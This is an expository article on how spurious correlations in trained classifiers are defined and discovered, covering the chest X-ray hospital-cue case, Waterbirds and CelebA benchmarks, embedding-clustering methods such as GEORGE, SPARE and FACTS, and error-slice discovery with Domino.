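# Discovering Spurious Correlations in Trained Models by Clustering, Explanation and Human Debugging

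## What a spurious correlation is and what discovering one involves

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the correct answer and a feature irrelevant to the task. Models readily learn such links. A model that relies on one scores well where the link holds and fails where it doesn't, and its developers may discover this only once the model is in use. Finding the link earlier is hard when nobody knows what to look for. Researchers have tried clustering the examples or the errors, inspecting explanations of predictions, searching the model's internal concepts, and letting people correct the model.

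In a medical example of the problem, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, as described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

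The hospital of origin accounts for much of the gap. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. Another network could tell from the image alone which of the two hospitals it came from more than 99.9% of the time. When Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia network within each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts that one clue to the hospital was a small metal token, which technicians place at the edge of the image in slightly different positions at different hospitals. Zech and colleagues could not determine what other clues the images might have contained.

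The label is the answer attached to each example, here pneumonia or no pneumonia. A feature is any property of the input that might help predict the label, such as a cloudy patch in the lung or the position of the token. A cue is a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, such as the token. The spurious correlation is the link between cue and label in the data. A model relies on a cue if changing the cue alone changes the model's prediction, and many papers call this reliance a shortcut.

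A model can ignore a spurious correlation in its data, so the last two terms should be kept distinct. Papers in the field use them more loosely. The 2023 benchmark *Spawrious*, for example, reserves "spurious" for correlated features that the classifier actually uses, and notes that these features are not always harmful. Other papers call the cue a "confounder", which has a narrower meaning in causal statistics.

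### Two definitions of "spurious"

What makes a feature a mere cue is not fully settled. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, meaning that the same value of the attribute occurs with more than one label. For example, images with sand usually show camels but occasionally show a cow. Sand still predicts "camel" very well in such data, so "does not predict" has to be read loosely, as "does not determine". Ye and colleagues add that such correlations tend to change when the data come from a new source. The definition is practical because a program can count the exceptions if it has a list of which images contain sand.

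*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a correlation as spurious when the feature is not relevant to the task as people intend it. The correlation becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it. Under this definition, an irrelevant cue that matches the label in every training image is as spurious as one that matches it in most of them, whereas the one-to-many condition would exclude the perfect match.

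*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a perfect spurious correlation. Each training image shows a star or a moon. Stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. Most people would say the network was meant to learn shape, but nothing in the training images distinguished that rule from the one based on position. A perfect correlation is also the hardest kind to discover, because the data contain no exceptions on which the model could visibly fail.

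Defining the term by relevance therefore covers more of what people worry about, but it requires someone to specify the task. The statistical definition, which calls a correlation spurious when it is not causal, avoids this requirement but fits machine learning badly. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed, only 12 used a causal definition. The most common complaint, made in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to carry over to new data; 104 papers cited relevance, 80 cited harm and 53 cited what a human would use, with some papers counted more than once.

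### Correlations in the world and correlations from sampling

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from sampling. Cows graze on grass, so any ordinary collection of cow photographs will link the two. Collecting a hundred times as many photographs would not remove that link. Geirhos and colleagues make the more general point that scaling up a dataset does not remove opportunities for a model to rely on such correlations.

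Ye and colleagues list the two ways sampling creates correlations. The first is noise. In a small sample, cloudy skies may happen to appear mostly with one class, and a larger sample dilutes the coincidence. The second is selection, where the way people gather the data ties a feature to the label. Gathering more data in the same way does not fix this problem.

The hospital study shows that the choice of patients alone can create a spurious correlation and inflate a test score. Zech and colleagues assembled artificial cohorts with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varying only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on test images from the same cohort. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's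 score rose on test images from the same cohort but not on images from Indiana.

The risk from a spurious correlation depends partly on its source. A correlation that holds in the world, such as cows appearing on grass, may help a model for years, though it can fail on exceptions such as a cow on a beach. A correlation created by how the data was selected can disappear as soon as the model is used outside the setting where the data was collected.

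### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains 500 photographs of cows, nearly all on grass, and 500 of camels, nearly all on sand. The background is the cue. An image is cue-aligned if its background suggests the right animal, such as a cow on grass, and cue-conflicting if it suggests the wrong one, such as a cow on sand. Suppose also that a model uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand.

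| Group | Images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (cue-aligned) | 490 | 490 |
| Camel on sand (cue-aligned) | 490 | 490 |
| Cow on sand (cue-conflicting) | 10 | 0 |
| Camel on grass (cue-conflicting) | 10 | 0 |

The model gets 980 of 1,000 right, or 98%, but it scores 0% on the conflicting images. On a balanced test with 250 images of each kind, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

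The usual way to check a model is to set aside a random sample of the collected images before training and test on those. The set-aside images are then also 98% aligned and 2% conflicting, so the background-only model scores about 98% on them too. The test can even rank the wrong model higher. A model that recognises the animals themselves and errs on 3% of images, whatever the background, would score 97% on this test. On the balanced test it would also score 97%, while the background-only model would score 50%.

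The remedy is to score the parts of the data separately. A group is the set of examples that share both a label and the presence or absence of a cue, so the table above has four. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and the model's accuracy on it is $\mathrm{Acc}_g$, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g .$$

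In the example, the average accuracy is 0.98 and the worst-group accuracy is 0. Worst-group accuracy has two weaknesses. With ten images in a group, each image changes the score by ten percentage points, and computing the score requires first knowing which cue to split the images by.

### Why training favours the easy cue

Training can produce the background-only model, even though the animal is the better predictor, partly because ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, and the 20 conflicting images are only a fiftieth of those examples. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy, the most common measure of error for classifiers, does little to make a network keep learning once a simple predictor works.

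But networks tend to rely on simple features even when more complex ones also predict the class. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. A network given only the photographs told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy, but the four architectures trained on the combined images used only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs between examples left their predictions unchanged, while swapping the digits scrambled them.

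A further experiment used artificial data in which the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and several more complex features allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached only about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was removed.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the vague idea of a "simple" feature with two quantities that can be varied separately. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, for example because it takes up more of the picture. The researchers trained networks on pairs of features and found that the networks relied on a sufficiently available feature over a more predictive one. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear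 units was enough to produce it. In one test, the images held a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A standard image network favoured the larger shape even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the class more reliably. This may be why networks so often rely on backgrounds, which are large, rather than the objects in front of them.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves, for one small case, that a network learns a spurious cue before the true rule. The case is a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting the weights slightly after each small batch of examples. The true label depends on whether two input bits differ, which takes a nonlinear rule to compute. A third bit, the cue, agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. The network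 learns the cue exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly by a safe margin, learning slows down and the true rule stays suppressed. If the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the number of input bits grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the aligned examples and 0% on the conflicting ones, the same pattern as in the cow table. This happens with about as much data as would be enough to learn the true rule if the cue were absent. When the share of conflicting examples stays fixed, the paper offers only preliminary evidence of a milder effect, in which the network seems to learn the true rule eventually without forgetting the cue.

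The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A candidate model $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to write down, plus an average of $D(p)$ extra bits for every example it predicts imperfectly, so with $N$ examples the total to minimise is $L(p) + N\,D(p)$. A robust model that is longer but more accurate than the cue-based one wins only when

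$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{robust}}) - L(p_{\text{cue}})}{D(p_{\text{cue}}) - D(p_{\text{robust}})} .$$

In the cow and camel example, a background cue that is right 98% of the time takes about 0.14 more bits per image than a perfect rule. Over the 1,000 images, that adds up to about 141 bits, which is less than 18 characters of ordinary text. If describing what a cow looks like takes over 141 bits more than describing "green", the background cue has the lower total under this formula.

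However, Marty and colleagues also show that a very large dataset can make complicated cues worth learning when a smaller one would have ruled them out, so a bias towards simplicity sometimes protects against them. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a related result for training procedures. The simplicity bias of stochastic gradient descent helped when images of digits contained a faint spurious pixel, because the digit was the dominant feature. The bias hurt when the pixel was bright, and Muon, a newer procedure that learns features more evenly, did better. The safest reading of these experiments is that networks tend to learn whatever is easiest to extract, and that spurious cues are very often easy to extract.

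### Waterbirds and CelebA

To test a discovery method, researchers need data in which they already know the cue. They usually use two image collections, both in the form used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds are on land backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, only 184 show a landbird on water and 56 a waterbird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so the groups that are rare in training have enough test images for a stable score.

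CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the cue is gender. The 162,770 training images include 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, according to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Almost all the men have dark hair, but so do most of the women (71,629). A model given only the person's gender could therefore do no better than to predict "dark" every time, which would be right for 85% of the training images.

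Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks in the ordinary way. Average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. Gender alone cannot produce 94.8%, so the CelebA network must also use hair, with gender changing some of its predictions. Networks can rely on a cue to different degrees, and the model in the cow table, which relies on it entirely, is the extreme case. The same networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. They had fitted the exceptions too, so the fault appeared only on new images, which matters to anyone looking for cues in the training data.

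Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to minimise the error on whichever group they performed worst on, a method called group DRO. With early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Both datasets are still in standard use, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy for group DRO of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA.

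Group DRO needs a group label on every training image, so somebody must already know the cue and have marked where it occurs. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need such labels. To make the labels workable, the study treats one cue at a time and reduces continuous cues, such as background colour or object size, to yes or no, whereas real cues vary by degree and occur together.

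### Three tasks under one name

Where the labels do not exist, someone has to discover the cue, which involves three tasks. The first is to propose a candidate, such as the background or the token in the corner. This is the hard part when the cue is unknown, meaning that the person examining the model has neither named nor suspected it. The second is to show that the model relies on the candidate, since a correlation in the data does not prove that the model uses it. The third is to judge that the feature is irrelevant to the task, since heavy reliance on a relevant feature is not a fault.

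Experiments are best suited to the second job. Shah and colleagues tested directly whether a model uses a feature, by randomly swapping the digits and photographs as described above. If scrambling a feature changes no predictions, the model does not use it. Hermann and colleagues measured how closely a model's decisions follow the cue compared with the intended feature, then subtracted the same figure for the best possible classifier. When two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier may use both, so only the excess counts as bias.

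A study can finish one of these jobs without finishing the others. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) worked with 93,203 chest X-rays and trained networks on versions with parts of the image blacked out. With a rectangle around the lungs removed, a network still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the type of view. Networks trained on complete images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. These results are strong evidence that the networks rely on something outside the lungs, and obtaining them required no prior list of suspected features, but they don't identify what the networks rely on.

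Some of what lies outside the lungs is relevant to diagnosis. One of the five conditions in the study was an enlarged heart, and another was fluid around the lungs, which can remain visible when a mask covers only the lungs. Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident to read masked images, to learn whether a correct diagnosis was still possible for sound medical reasons. The same method gave more reassuring results on photographs of the eye, where a network trained to detect glaucoma did little better than chance once the optic disc was removed.

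The four approaches divide the three jobs differently. Clustering produces candidates as groups of examples that the model represents alike or gets wrong together, and leaves most of the testing and judging to whoever examines the clusters. Explanation methods mark the parts of an input that contributed to a prediction, such as a source tag on pictures of horses. This provides some evidence that the model relies on the marked part, and a viewer decides whether the model should use that part. Concept methods search for candidates inside the model and can test reliance by altering an internal feature, but a person still has to recognise what the feature represents and whether it matters to the task. In human debugging, people make the judgement from the start. Someone watching the model marks a feature it should not use, and retraining the model without that feature tests how much its predictions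 depended on it.

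## Grouping examples by how the model learns and represents them

A network trained on the cow and camel photographs is given the labels "cow" and "camel" but no information about backgrounds. If it relies on the background anyway, it will learn cows on sand later than cows on grass, represent them differently and classify them less reliably. Anyone can measure these differences without knowing that the cue is the background. Clustering methods use them to split each class into groups, and a person can then look at the groups to see how they differ.

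### Why a cue leaves a trace

One difference appears early in training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed a simplified network in which the cue has strength $\beta_s$, the relevant feature has strength $\beta_c$, and a share $\alpha$ of the training examples are cue-aligned. The network learns the cue faster if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c .$$

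The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the share of aligned examples minus the share of conflicting ones. In Waterbirds, 95% of the images are aligned, so the factor is 0.9, and the background outweighs the bird if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong. If only 60% were aligned, the background would have to be more than five times as strong.

When the condition holds, the expected loss for an initial period of training is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69) for aligned examples and above it for conflicting ones. A model that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of $\log 2$. The loss therefore separates the groups during this period, regardless of how typical the bird is. Fazla and Hashemi saw the same order of learning in a real network trained on Waterbirds. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background alone levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

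The cue also shapes the network's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents an input at some layer, and inputs that the network treats alike get similar lists. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA and then clustered its embeddings with k-means, which divides points into $k$ clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its own cluster. With eight clusters, 97.3% of the images matched the majority gender of their cluster, slightly more than the 97.0% that matched its majority hair colour. The network had never received a gender label. If the clusters were unrelated to gender, the match would have been about 58%, the share of training images that show women.

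This is strong evidence that the embedding encodes the cue, but weaker evidence that clustering finds the rare group. The unmatched 2.7% is about 4,400 images, and the training set contains only 1,387 blond men, so all of them could be in clusters of women without contradicting the figure.

### GEORGE: clustering the embeddings of each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses this property of embeddings in a method called GEORGE. The method first trains a network normally and collects the embedding of every training example. It then clusters each class separately, because the largest difference in the data might otherwise be between the classes. Finally, it treats each cluster as a group and trains a new network with group DRO, which minimises the error on the worst group. GEORGE relies on the cue separating the examples of a class in the embedding, and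 on the clustering algorithm finding that separation rather than another one.

The second assumption is easy to break. Suppose the embedding of each of the 500 cow photographs has two numbers. One is 2 for a grass background and −2 for sand. The other depends on something harmless, such as whether the photographer stood near or far, and is 0.6 for half the photographs and −0.6 for the rest. K-means looks for the clusters with the smallest total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres:

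| Clusters | Total squared distance |
|---|---|
| Grass (490), sand (10) | 180.0 |
| Near (250), far (250) | 156.8 |
| Grass and near (245), grass and far (245), sand (10) | 3.6 |

With two clusters, k-means splits the cows by camera distance, and each cluster gets 245 cows on grass and 5 on sand. The gap between backgrounds is more than three times as wide as the gap between near and far, but so few cows stand on sand that separating them would reduce the total squared distance within clusters by less than splitting near from far does. With three clusters, the ten cows on sand get their own cluster.

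In experiments, the main risk is using too few clusters, though the number needed depends on the data. Le and colleagues' repair method starts from k-means clusters, and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was low and unstable with fewer than eight. Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, needed only two clusters on Waterbirds, and using as many as 32 lowered their score only slightly.

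The choice of embedding can matter more. Roburin and colleagues kept the group DRO stage fixed and changed only what they clustered. Embeddings from near the end of a standard network, as in GEORGE, gave a worst-group accuracy of 53.7% on CelebA, while Gram matrices from another network gave 77.9%. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of a network's feature channels is active together across an image, which captures texture and colour better than layout. A cue may therefore be easier to detect in one representation than in another, and someone who doesn't know the cue has no obvious way to choose between them.

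### SPARE and FACTS: clustering when the cue dominates

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) introduces SPARE, which moves the clustering to the first few epochs, or passes through the training data. SPARE clusters the examples of each class by the network's outputs, the scores it gives to the possible answers. In the cow example, the network might early on give "cow" a probability of 90% for cows on grass and 20% for cows on sand. Both probabilities may approach 100% later in training, so clustering then could miss the difference. The paper proves that, in a two-layer network, the groups separate early if the spurious correlation is strong enough.

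SPARE then continues training but draws examples from small clusters more often. By default, the chance of drawing an example is inversely proportional to the size of its cluster, so each of the 10 cows on sand would be drawn 49 times as often as each of the 490 on grass. SPARE needs only one network, whereas GEORGE trains one to find the groups and another to use them.

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) gathers worst-group accuracies for both methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured digits in which 99.5% of each class shares one colour.

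| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 54.9% | 76.4% |
| SPARE | 89.8% | 90.3% | 83.0% |
| Group DRO with true group labels | 89.9% | 88.9% | 78.5% |

These scores are the strongest practical argument for recovering groups without naming the cue. SPARE receives no group labels for its training images, yet it matches or beats a method that has one for every image. However, the same paper lists SPARE among the methods that use group labels on validation data (the examples set aside for choosing a method's settings), so its disadvantage is smaller than the training labels alone suggest.

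FACTS, which Yenamandra and colleagues published in 2023, strengthens the trace before looking for it. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes, it starts by training a network with a large weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty discourages the network from memorising exceptions, so it leans more heavily on the easy cue. FACTS then fits a mixture model to the examples of each class. Such a model treats the embeddings $z$ as draws from several overlapping clouds,

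$$p(z) = \sum_{k} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where cloud $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the points. The shares can be very unequal, and each example gets a probability of belonging to each cloud instead of a fixed assignment.

The cow example shows why amplification should help. If the penalty shrank the camera-distance number from 0.6 to 0.3 and left the background number unchanged, the total for the grass and sand split would fall from 180 to 45. Even k-means with two clusters would then find the cows on sand. But FACTS assumes that heavy regularisation makes the model rely more on the cue than on the relevant feature. If the relevant feature is the simpler of the two, the same penalty will amplify the relevant feature instead.

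### Looking for fragile examples after training

SPARE and FACTS need control over training, but developers often have only the trained network. Its loss may not help identify the exceptions, because the network may have fitted them too, as the networks of Sagawa and colleagues did.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (August 2026) proposes a different signal for this situation. After training has converged, the method perturbs the training images and flags those for which the network's output changes most. It treats these images as the conflicting group and retrains with more weight on them.

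The reasoning is that a network can classify an aligned image by a rule that covers thousands of others, but may have to memorise a conflicting one. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for the right answer and is correct when the total is positive. For a cow on grass, the background might contribute +4 and the animal +1, giving +5. For a cow on sand, the background contributes −4 and the animal +1, so the network needs more than +3 from details peculiar to that photograph, such as a particular patch of pixels. If it has memorised details that contribute +5, the total is +2 and the answer is correct. A perturbation that wipes out half of this memorised evidence brings the total to −0.5 and flips the answer, which wouldn't happen for the cow on grass because its total includes no memorised evidence.

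Research on memorisation supports this account by measuring the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. If $\delta$ is a small random change that varies each input value independently with variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\delta)] - \ell(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}\, H(x),$$

where $H(x)$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input and its trace is the curvature. High curvature therefore means that small random changes raise the loss quickly. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves a theoretical link between curvature and memorisation, and its authors found that images with low curvature were typical of their class while those with high curvature were rare or difficult.

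On Waterbirds, the perturbation method raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Accuracy rose in the two cue-conflicting groups and fell by one to two percentage points in the aligned groups.

The method flagged about twice as many images as the 240 conflicting ones in the Waterbirds training set, so at least half of the flagged images were false alarms. These did little harm to the repair, since they only meant giving some aligned images extra weight, but they would matter more to a person looking through the flagged images for a common property. The evidence is also limited, because the paper reports a single training run on a single dataset, makes no matched comparison with earlier methods, and does not test whether the result depends on the size of the perturbation's kernel.

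Networks memorise mislabelled images as well as cue-conflicting ones. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) deliberately mislabelled 1% to 10% of the images in several datasets and trained networks to fit them all. The curvature of the loss around each image separated the mislabelled images from the rest with an AUC between 0.84 and 1. In the standard photo datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly half of the 100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with different labels. If perturbation sensitivity behaves similarly, selecting images by it will pick out labelling errors along with cue-conflicting images, and retraining with more weight on the errors would teach the network to repeat them.

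### When the assumptions fail

Most of these methods need the cue to be the stronger or easier feature. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, worked out exactly how strong it must be in a simple model. Each embedding contains a cue of size $B$, a relevant feature of size 1 and some noise, and the cue agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the examples. Conflicting examples end up nearer to the centre of the wrong class, which is how their method detects them, only if

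$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1 .$$

With 98% of the cows on grass, $B$ has to exceed about 1.02. At $B = 2$, a cow on sand has a squared distance of 15.4 from the centre of the cows and 4.0 from the centre of the camels, so it stands out. At $B = 0.5$, the squared distances are about 1.0 and 4.0, and it lies among the other cows. A cue this small does less damage, but a network could still use it to decide doubtful cases.

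Methods that read groups from a network's early mistakes weaken in the same way. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derived the share of conflicting examples among the mistakes of a network that follows the cue except in a small fraction $\epsilon$ of cases:

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)} .$$

For Waterbirds with $\epsilon = 0.02$, about 72% of the mistakes are conflicting images, which make up only 5% of the data. At $\epsilon = 0.10$ the same formula gives 32%, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$ it gives 5%, no better than picking images at random.

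Garg and colleagues used such mistakes to split each class into an easy and a hard branch. The hard branches contained 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard branch contained 73.3% of blond men, but the easy branch contained only 74.2% of blond women. Blond women outnumber blond men by more than sixteen to one in the training set, so even if only a modest share of the women are misplaced, they could outnumber the men in the hard branch. Garg and colleagues warn of this effect and note that the method fails if the conflicting examples are easy to learn.

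A feature that is easy to learn and produces clear groups may still be the right one to use. In Li and colleagues' example of coloured digits, colour is a spurious cue if the task is to read the digit, but it is the answer if the task is to name the colour. The images could be identical in both cases, and colour would be easy to learn in both, so clustering alone can't distinguish them.

Groups become smaller and more numerous when there are several cues. Three yes-or-no cues divide each class into eight groups, some of which may hold only a handful of examples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes FACTS as suitable only where there is at most one cue. SPARE did better, reaching a worst-group accuracy of about 77% on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object, such as a fireplug or a cow, are linked to the type of car. CoBalT, introduced in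 *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, reached 80% by dividing each image into regions and clustering those, so that one image can belong to several clusters. This helps less when the cue, such as the colour of a digit, has no region of its own.

A different problem arises when the data lack a whole group. In the skin-cancer images that Le and colleagues used, 8,349 of the 17,881 benign cases show coloured patches stuck to the skin, but none of the 2,513 malignant cases do, so there are no malignant images with patches to cluster or give more weight to. Clustering can still reveal the cue because only some benign images have patches, and the easy benign branch of Garg and colleagues caught 99.7% of those. If every benign image had a patch, this difference would disappear. The stars and moons images of Geirhos and colleagues are close to this case, since the stars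 appear in two positions but there are no exceptions to cluster.

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, compare two datasets instead of relying on ease of learning alone. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to split the training data into groups that predict the label well there but relate to it differently in the second dataset. Grass might predict "cow" 98% of the time in the training data and 50% of the time in a balanced collection, whereas the animal's shape would predict it equally well in both. The second dataset need not have labels, but its mix of groups must differ from that of the training data; otherwise, GIC reduces to ordinary training. GIC would also miss a cue that relates to the label in the same way in every available dataset.

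### Clusters without names and settings without labels

These methods return numbered clusters, and someone has to look at the images in each cluster and decide what they share, such as a background. The SPARE paper identifies cues this way on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. On Waterbirds and CelebA, researchers can skip this step because they already know the cue and only need to check how well the clusters match it. High scores on these datasets therefore show that a method can recover groups, but give little evidence about whether a person could have worked out what the groups were.

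The obvious name for a cluster may also be slightly wrong. Han and Zou examined CelebA images that GIC had assigned to the wrong gender and found that 91.7% were women with short hair grouped with the men, and the rest were men with long hair. Someone inspecting those clusters might reasonably call them "short hair" and "long hair". Roburin and colleagues found that their clusters differed from the official Waterbirds labels on some ambiguous backgrounds, such as "water" scenes full of vegetation. In such cases, the cluster may describe what the network represents better than the label does.

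Methods designed to work without group labels have often still relied on them to choose settings, such as the number of clusters or when to stop training. Roburin and colleagues traced GEORGE's training settings to the original group DRO experiments, which selected them using true group labels. According to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), several methods that train without group labels still tune their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The SPARE paper says the method avoids extensive tuning, but Le and colleagues count it among the methods that need group labels to choose the early epoch at which to cluster.

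Group information in the validation set can raise worst-group accuracy substantially. JTT, a method that retrains with extra weight on the examples a briefly trained network got wrong, reaches a worst-group accuracy of 81.5% on CelebA with early stopping based on true group labels. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* reports 40.6% with early stopping based on average accuracy, below the 47.7% of ordinary training. On Waterbirds, validation images provide group information even without group labels, because half of each class appears on each background. Le and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on a subset of the training images balanced only by class, and worst-group accuracy was 75.5%. They cite an earlier result of 92.6% for the same procedure with validation images. Someone who doesn't know the spurious cue could not build such a validation set.

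Later work suggests that inferred groups can replace the true labels for this purpose. Roburin and colleagues chose their settings by the worst accuracy on their own clusters and reached 80.3% on CelebA, compared with 77.9% using settings that others had tuned on true groups. CoBalT reached 89.2% there when inferred groups determined when to stop training and 88.0% when human labels did, a difference within the variation between runs. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) argues that precise validation labels are unnecessary if one can split the validation data into parts with sufficiently different mixes of groups. The validation data must still contain enough cue-conflicting examples for such a split to pick up.

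## Grouping the model's errors into describable slices

The clustering methods above group examples by how a network learns or represents them, and the resulting groups may be unrelated to its mistakes. When k-means split the cows by camera distance, for example, each cluster had the same share of cows on sand. Slice discovery methods also use the model's errors to look for slices, which are subsets of data on which the model does worse than average and whose members share a property that a person can describe, such as showing a cow on sand.

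A slice needs both a high error rate and a common theme, and either is easy to get without the other. A random handful of misclassified photographs has an error rate of 100% but no common theme, while "photographs of cows" has a clear theme but an unremarkable error rate. The methods usually search images held out from training, because the network may have learned to classify even the exceptions in its training data correctly.

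### Domino

The best-known method is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The first of its three steps turns each image into an embedding with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar embeddings. For chest X-rays and brain recordings, the researchers trained similar models on doctors' reports. Domino needs only the predictions of the classifier being examined, so it also works on models available only through an API.

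The second step fits a mixture model. Each slice $S_j$ has a centre and spread in the embedding space, and also a typical mix of labels and predictions. If image $i$ has embedding $z_i$, label $y_i$ and prediction $\hat{y}_i$, the fitting procedure maximises

$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10, and an example shows why it needs to be large. Suppose the model calls a cow on sand a camel, and the photograph could be assigned to either of two slices. Slice A contains correctly classified cows, and the probability of the prediction "camel" in it is 5%. Slice B contains cows misclassified as camels, and the probability is 90%, so the prediction favours B by a factor of 18. But the embedding can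 have many dimensions, and Domino reduces it to 128 if it has more. If the photograph fits A better by a factor of just 1.2 in each of 128 dimensions, the embedding favours A by a factor of $1.2^{128}$, or about 14 billion. With $\gamma = 1$, the photograph is therefore assigned to A. Raising $\gamma$ to 10 turns the factor of 18 into $18^{10}$, or about 3.6 trillion, which is enough to move the photograph to B.

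Too large a $\gamma$ would group errors that share only their type, so the researchers advise lowering it when slices look incoherent.

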